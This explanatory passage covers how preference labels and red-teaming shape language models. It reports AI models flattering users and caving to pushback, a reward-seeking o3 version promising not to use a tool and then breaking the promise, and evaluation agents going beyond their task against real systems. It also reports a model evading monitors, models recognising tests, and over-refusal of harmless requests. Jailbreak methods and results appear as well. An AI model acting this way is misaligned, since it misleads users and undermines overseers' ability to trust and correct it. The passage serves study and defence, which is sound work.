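The developer puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself until the predictions fit the labels. For example, if β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the gap is log 4, or 1.39, and the formula predicts that labellers choose A 80% of the time.

DPO is simpler to run because there is one fewer model to train and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In its basic form, it learns only from pairs the developer already has. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes such data as generally easier to get than new comparisons, mostly because others have published datasets. But DPO fits the same formula to the same labels, so it offers no protection against wrong labels.

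### Why the labels go stale

A developer can't keep reusing one set of comparisons, however good, because training changes the model's answers. If an early model often rambles, labellers will mostly choose the clearer answer, and the reward model will learn to tell clear answers from rambling ones. Once training has stopped the rambling, nearly every answer is clear, and the reward model has had little training in telling a clear correct answer from a clear wrong one.

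Meta's 2023 chatbot model is the standard example of how human comparisons shape a model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that labellers wrote a request, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, 14 by Lambert's count, and totalled over 1.4 million. Meta used them to train a series of reward models and five successive versions of the chatbot, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round of training, it collected comparisons of the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it was trained on.

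The older labels still had some value. Meta kept other organisations' published comparisons in its training data, saw no harm from them, and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. The reward model's accuracy was also still rising with more data when the project ended.

Labelling also gets harder as the model improves. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the labeller's choice 81% of the time when the labeller had rated one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. A better model presumably gives fewer obviously bad answers, so more comparisons will be close. Lambert says the need for fresh comparisons is not well documented, but he sees evidence for it in the repeated rounds of labelling behind Llama 2 and the early versions of Claude. If fresh comparisons are needed, labelling is a recurring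 expense, and a developer that stops paying for it will have a reward model suited to an older version of its product.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and labellers choose the flattering one 57% of the time. Few people would notice this bias in a labeller's work. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives flattery a bonus of 0.3 points.

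Suppose that the starting model flatters users in 10% of its answers and that β is 0.1. Optimizing the training objective fully would multiply the odds of flattery by exp(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or about 20, raising flattery from 10% of answers to 69%. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.3, flattery would rise to only 23%. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and flattery is never the only difference between answers. But the example shows why a developer can't judge the effect of a bias from its size in the labels.

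Human comparisons can teach a model to write longer answers. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length, and that training against those reward models consistently made answers longer. Labellers aren't necessarily wrong to prefer longer answers, which may be more thorough, but length becomes a problem when the model adds words that raise the score without improving the answer.

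Flattery is harder to measure, because agreeing with the user is often correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it or to like it. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but apologised and switched to India when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged in this way. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

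Sharma and colleagues tested whether labellers were responsible, using 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then tested which features predicted the labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

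In another experiment, the researchers wrote a short correction for each of 266 common misconceptions. They also generated a longer correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Human labellers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, but they couldn't look anything up.

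Sharma and colleagues did not attribute sycophancy entirely to RLHF. Some kinds increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Picking the answer the reward model scored highest from several candidates reduced some kinds.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the labels in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, grading how far each answer agreed with the user in three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which includes the data just described; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models; and Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture differing values. The table's last column excludes ties.

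| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | More agreeable answer won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these weak preferences undermine the simple explanation that labellers teach models to flatter. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, which is when a developer should want the model to agree. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

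This correction is useful, but it doesn't rule out the labels as a source of the bias. A 59% preference is about the size of the one in the hypothetical example above, which training could amplify severalfold. The researchers also note that a model trained on a dataset with many correct users may learn more generally that agreement is rewarded. But their comparison suggests that the bias depends on whom a developer asks and how, so better labelling could reduce it.

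Researchers have also found causes of sycophancy unrelated to labellers. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A chatbot could therefore be sycophantic even if its developer's labels never rewarded flattery.

### Refusing too much

Labellers can also teach a model to be too cautious. *Llama 2* includes an answer that a labeller wrote for the chatbot to imitate. The user had asked for a brutal roast of themselves, with swearing. The labeller declined, said that vulgar language is never acceptable, and suggested "constructive feedback" instead. Meta presented this as a good safety example, but the only person the roast could have hurt had asked for it. Many users would call the reply over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

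Over-refusal is a natural result of how developers collect harmlessness data. Meta told safety labellers to concentrate on adversarial requests, which are often right to refuse. Suppose a dataset has many requests containing the word "kill", and labellers preferred the refusal for 95% of them. A reward model that relied only on that word would score refusal 2.9 points higher, even when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process. Teaching the model the difference requires harmless requests that look dangerous, for which labellers preferred the helpful answer.

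Meta left out any comparison in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would prefer the safer answer. This seems reasonable for answers about bomb-making. But if the safety guidelines wrongly class a rude joke as unsafe, a labeller who prefers the joke to a safe answer can't correct the mistake, because Meta drops that comparison.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model would have had to pick the better answer and recognise hostile requests at the same time. It also mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training, which made that model more accurate when both answers were safe. These measures reduce confusion between the two goals, but the developer still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

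### Answers that persuade without being right

Labellers reward what looks correct to them, so a model can get better at looking correct without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show that this can happen without anyone intending it. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, allowing three minutes for a passage and ten for a program.

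After RLHF, human judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Wrong answers in particular became more convincing. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the judges accepted 70% of wrong answers to questions about a passage, up from 47%. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible invented statistics, and to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests the judges tried.

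The experiment has serious flaws. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could improve mainly by sounding more convincing. When they re-ran the training, the model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and fixed some smaller problems, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

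The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original team argued that popular training software commonly cuts texts short. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real labellers don't have time to check long documents either. The second point has some force, since a labeller with three minutes to check a long passage is also partly guessing. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that training will improve the presentation of answers if whoever scores them can't check them.

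Other experiments have found similar effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's minds substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Rewards that also depended on the model's methods, combined with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model, improved both its conduct and its persuasiveness.

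### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The critics of Wen and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval has misled people in a real product, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than to the judgement of paid labellers. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The account here comes mostly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

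By then OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined many reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

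Automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. No test that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". These testers did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the good metrics over its experts' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

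The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

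By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

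The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had made the model more likely to please users in the moment, and the test confirmed that users were pleased. The useful warning came from people who judged the model by a different standard. Thumbs-up data made the model worse in this case, though it is an attractive substitute for paid judgement because it costs a developer almost nothing and comes in enormous quantities. OpenAI doesn't explain what made up its main reward signal, so the episode isn't evidence that paid labellers in particular would have prevented the problem.

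### Models that learn to please the grader

In all these cases, training rewarded the wrong behaviour. A model may also behave as its developer wants during training because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They use "grader" to mean whatever scores or monitors the model, such as a reward model or an automatic test of its code.

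A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developer intends will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader favoured one thing and OpenAI's leadership or its users wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the roles reversed. If the two copies behaved differently, each following the grader's supposed preferences, the model was reward-seeking. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because capable models can recognise that as a test.

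The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

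The late version's written reasoning sometimes made the choice explicit. In one case, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, noted that the grader would run tests on the code, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose such transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common this reasoning is.

The grader's influence also grew in trivial matters, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against the leadership and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general. On two of the four main coding tasks, however, the evidence that the grader's influence grew was mixed.

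This evidence comes from automatic graders and programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. It does not show whether months of training against human comparisons would teach a model to please labellers in the same way. If such training did, more comparisons of the same kind would do little to correct the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what labellers want will get high scores from them whatever its reasons.

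## How red-teaming teams look for failures

Labellers can only judge answers to existing requests, so red-teamers look for requests that nobody has tried yet. They work in a cycle of deciding which harms and attackers matter, recruiting testers, giving them access, letting them attack, grading the results, repairing the model or its safeguards, and testing again.

### Choosing harms, people and access

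A developer can't test for everything, so it starts with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system, what they would want and what currently stops them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company's main worry in biology and chemistry was a novice using the model to make a known weapon. OpenAI expected the novice to need tailored help over many steps, so it worried less about a single dangerous answer than about a jailbreak that keeps working. In cybersecurity it singled out three scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets malicious code spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. Attacks like these take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. The testing therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

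A threat model also determines what nobody looks for, such as the flattery that OpenAI's safety tests missed in the GPT-4o update.

Teams next look for people who understand the chosen harms. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes in-house staff setting the first priorities and outside experts then refining or widening them. When OpenAI invited applications to its network of outside red-teamers, it looked for expertise in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. Technical ability was helpful but not required. A doctor, for example, can recognise a dangerous dose without knowing how to program. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*.

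What testers can find depends on which version of the model they receive. They can use an early version without safeguards to learn how much the model could help an attacker, but not to find gaps in safeguards added later. Testers may get several versions in turn for this reason. They also need instructions, a way to record what they find, and an interface, which may be the product as customers see it or a direct connection that lets software send requests in bulk.

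### Attacking, grading and repairing

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Four experts asked a chatbot in various ways how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave them a recipe.

Somebody then has to decide whether an attack worked. This can be hard to judge, because a model may comply with a request for a weapon by inventing instructions that wouldn't work. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker makes the model fail, and that figure depends heavily on the grader. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm,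 while 23 gave none.

Wan and colleagues then gave eight automatic graders the same 1,040 responses from two older Meta models. One grader put the success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Another put it at 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the ranking. One of the researchers graded the responses by hand and found rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, hardly any difference. The first grader missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while the second counted refusals as successes because they mentioned bombs. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the responses, but 39 of the 48 successes that the researcher identified were among the other 112.

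A panel of models can correct some of a grader's mistakes. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models. It had five other models re-judge every apparent jailbreak, and counted only those that at least four confirmed. This removes false alarms but can't recover a jailbreak that the first grader missed. Human graders have trouble too. OpenAI notes that as models learn more about specialised subjects, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

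Repairs take several forms. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's biological safeguards. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, the two teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by fixing the product, to others by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining its classifiers, the models that monitor conversations for harmful content. Some of the gaps were in the product rather than in what the model had learned, and they let malicious content through without triggering moderation.

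CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its testers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, which worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

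Jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Sometimes a developer changes the design instead of blocking one attack at a time. Anthropic did this with its classifiers after AISI and CAISI had attacked several versions of them, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

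Red teams have to retest a system to find out whether a repair worked, and the retest can go wrong. After AISI broke the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated them several times. But The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how effective the final version was.

Developers also re-run old attacks on new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. On one set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Comparisons like this can exaggerate the new model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that the attacks in its fixed test set were designed to break earlier models, so those models naturally do badly on it. To test whether Astra also resisted unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the set from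 an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

### Anthropic's exercise of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest accounts a developer has given of a whole red-teaming exercise. This work was behind the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the US, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which took half an hour or less, and the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

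Each red-teamer tried to make an assistant say something harmful, usually over one to four exchanges, and then rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The instructions let them choose any topic and did not define harm. The red-teamers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), without knowing which model they were talking to.

| Model | What made it safer | Result |
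|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing; it saw one example conversation | No trend with size |
| Prompted | It saw 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | It wrote 16 answers, and red-teamers saw the two that a reward model scored least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, but often evasive |
| RLHF | Anthropic trained it against the same reward model | Harder to attack as size increased |

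Larger RLHF models did better when the reward model did the scoring, which suggested that safety training works better on larger models. But Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on that score, and the red-teamers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types.

The red-teamers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 conversations, then measured agreement among the reviewers and the red-teamer using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the red-teamer's own rating raised it to 0.55 at best. The researchers called this agreement poor to fair, meaning that people who read the same transcript often disagreed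 about whether the model had done anything wrong.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. Some worked from a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. This earned them good money because they were paid by the task, but it revealed little. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Some people asked how to make bombs or drugs, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they knew enough to judge the answers. Anthropic's own staff also attacked the models informally and found a class of role-play attacks that was absent from the dataset.

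Participants generally said they enjoyed the work. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 out of 4. This is some evidence that red-teaming need not harm the people who do it, though these reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it, and had daily contact with the research staff.

The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. Engineers' time and computing brought the total to at least $600,000.

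### Who does the attacking

Anthropic's exercise relied on crowdworkers, who are one of several kinds of red team. Each kind tends to miss different things.

| Team | Strength | Usual access | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Numbers and variety | A chat window | Harms that take expertise to recognise |
| In-house staff | Knowledge of the system | Every version, at any time | Assumptions they share with the people who built it |
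| Outside experts | Knowledge of a field | Selected versions, often before release | Fields from which nobody was invited |
| Contests and bounties | Many independent attackers | Mostly finished products | Anything that earns no prize |
| Government institutes | Security expertise, including secret knowledge | Whatever developers agree to share | Harms outside their remit |

Outside experts usually explore many topics without going far into any of them, which OpenAI says is deliberate. The developer uses the experts' findings as "seeds" to write more examples of the same problem and build a test it can repeat on later models.

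Contests and bounties reach people developers wouldn't think of hiring. A bounty programme pays outsiders who report a way past the safeguards. AISI and the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. But prizes influence what people try, as payment by the task did on Mechanical Turk. If a contest pays for each successful attack, entrants have good reason to repeat a method that works.

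AISI has about 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star reports that staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. AISI focuses mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, rather than on ordinary failures such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. It has no regulatory power and doesn't learn how developers train their leading models. It keeps much of its research private, which keeps dangerous details out of public view but makes its conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

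Even a well-funded institute has trouble keeping its tests hard enough. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network that AISI had built to test hacking ability. Once a model completes a test, the test no longer shows the limits of the model's abilities.

The tests can also do harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given them internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened.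 AISI resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

### What testers need besides skill

A skilled tester with an ordinary account can do only part of the job. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes so it could find problems while they were still easy to fix. OpenAI also gave AISI its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Testers could use these to see why an attack had failed and where to try next.

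AISI also received helpful-only versions of the models. These show what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and testers can compare their answers with jailbroken ones to see whether an attack has lowered the quality, as some attacks do.

Testers need many attempts as well. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. Ten attempts will find a failure about 10% of the time, 100 will find one 63% of the time, and 500 will almost always find one. A model that looks secure after an afternoon of testing may therefore fail after a week of it. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra, where the model passes only if it resists all *n* of the attacker's attempts.

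An ordinary user who made hundreds of dangerous requests would probably be banned, so OpenAI switched off bans for AISI. This makes testing more efficient and the result more pessimistic. By the end of the collaboration, AISI could still find universal attacks, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. That protection is weaker against someone who can keep opening new accounts.

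### How much longer experts now need

AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick that got the earlier model to answer requests about biological misuse. Getting the later model to answer them took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

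This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it comes from a single pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports that on one model AISI's experts needed about five hours to break the protections against biological misuse and 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content.

AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Some of the universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also took only hours to find. These times don't form a trend because the tests involved different harms and set-ups. They do show that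 a small expert team could still break a leading model's safeguards within a working day.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from its public competition. Differences in test scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money that developers put into building and testing them. Developers also choose which of their products get the best protection.

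Open-weight models are harder to defend because their parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter them. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Davies estimates that they are 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a red team makes *n* attempts and the model never fails. If the attempts were independent random samples of how people will use the model, simple statistics would show how much this proves. With a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is

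(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For large *n*, this drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a run with no failures, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The team would need 10 million clean trials to bring that number down to 300.

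The calculation also assumes the grader catches every failure. One of the classifiers Wan and colleagues tested missed 21 of the 48 successes the researcher had found. If a grader catches only 27 of every 48 failures, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*, and the same 10,000 trials are consistent with up to about 530,000 failures in a billion.

Developers can use random sampling to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its policy on harassment. When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. The method is useful for forecasting the failures users will meet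 by accident, but of little use for predicting what a determined attacker could achieve.

Red-teamers choose requests they expect to cause trouble rather than sampling at random, so if 5% of their attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the model fails 5% of its users. They can also only try attacks they have thought of, so a success rate of zero doesn't rule out others that would work. OpenAI has acknowledged that red-teaming alone can't give the probability of harmful output.

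The attacks aren't independent either. If 10,000 attempts are slight rewordings of 100 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would raise the limit to 3%. Ganguli and colleagues' dataset, which includes templated attacks and many attempts by the same 50 contributors, shows how easily this can happen.

Random tests also give little protection against attackers who learn, however many of those tests the model passes. A flaw that random requests would trigger once in a billion uses may cause no trouble for months. But once someone finds a reliable way to trigger it, they can repeat it at will and tell others, and the failure rate for those people rises from almost zero to almost one.

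For deliberate misuse, the cost of finding a working attack is therefore a better measure than a failure rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimated this cost for four models. FAR.AI used software that recombined known tricks into a vast range of attacks, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this method would cost more than $14,000.

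FAR.AI calls the clean result "not a certificate of safety". Its figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who adapted the attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's software found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, for example, although AISI's experts had found them in every round of testing before release. Repairs OpenAI made between the two sets of tests may explain some of the difference.

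### When the model recognises a test

Red-teaming assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, but models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. When AISI checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research, the model showed that it knew it was in a test in 3.2% of one set of runs and 9% of another. AISI found no confirmed sabotage in the first set, but said that this awareness limits confidence that the low sabotage rates would hold in real use.

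Suppose a model recognises a share *s* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials then provide evidence about its usual behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *s*)), where *n* is the number of clean trials. If *s* is 9%, the limit is 3.3/*n*, which is only slightly higher. If *s* is 90%, it is 30/*n*, and 10,000 clean trials would be consistent with up to three million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no limit.

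Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested, because testers mostly count the cases in which the model writes down its suspicion. Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of its samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI repeats Apollo's warning that the newer model may be less aware of tests, or may just reveal its awareness less often. Models probably recognise some kinds of test more often than others. A scenario that tempts a model to sabotage its developer looks more contrived than a routine programming task, so the most important tests may be the easiest to recognise.

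A model's ability to recognise a test is less of a problem when red-teamers are testing safeguards against misuse. A real attacker's request looks much like a tester's, so a model that becomes cautious with one will probably become cautious with the other. It is more serious when they are testing what a model does on its own initiative. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

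Tests based on real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But that comparison depends on how reliably the system flags misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers pushed it to.

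## What the work costs

A developer pays for the labour, computing and tools that preference labelling and red-teaming require. It may also lose money if the work delays the model's release or makes the model less useful to customers. Labour is the easiest of these costs for outsiders to estimate, mainly from vendors' prices and revenue, but a short delay can cost a large developer far more than the labels.

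### From one comparison to a contract

*The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, puts the price of one human comparison between $0.30 and $0.67, while Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, put it at about $5 to $20 in 2025. Both may be right, because the price depends on who does the comparing and how long it takes.

The cost also depends on how much of the developer's payment the vendor keeps. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of figures from the US outlet The Information. At that rate, the developer pays about $1.50 for every dollar a labeller earns. The table applies this ratio to three kinds of labeller, using assumed times.

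| Labeller's pay | Time per comparison | Labeller earns | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour | 2 minutes | $0.50 | $0.75 |
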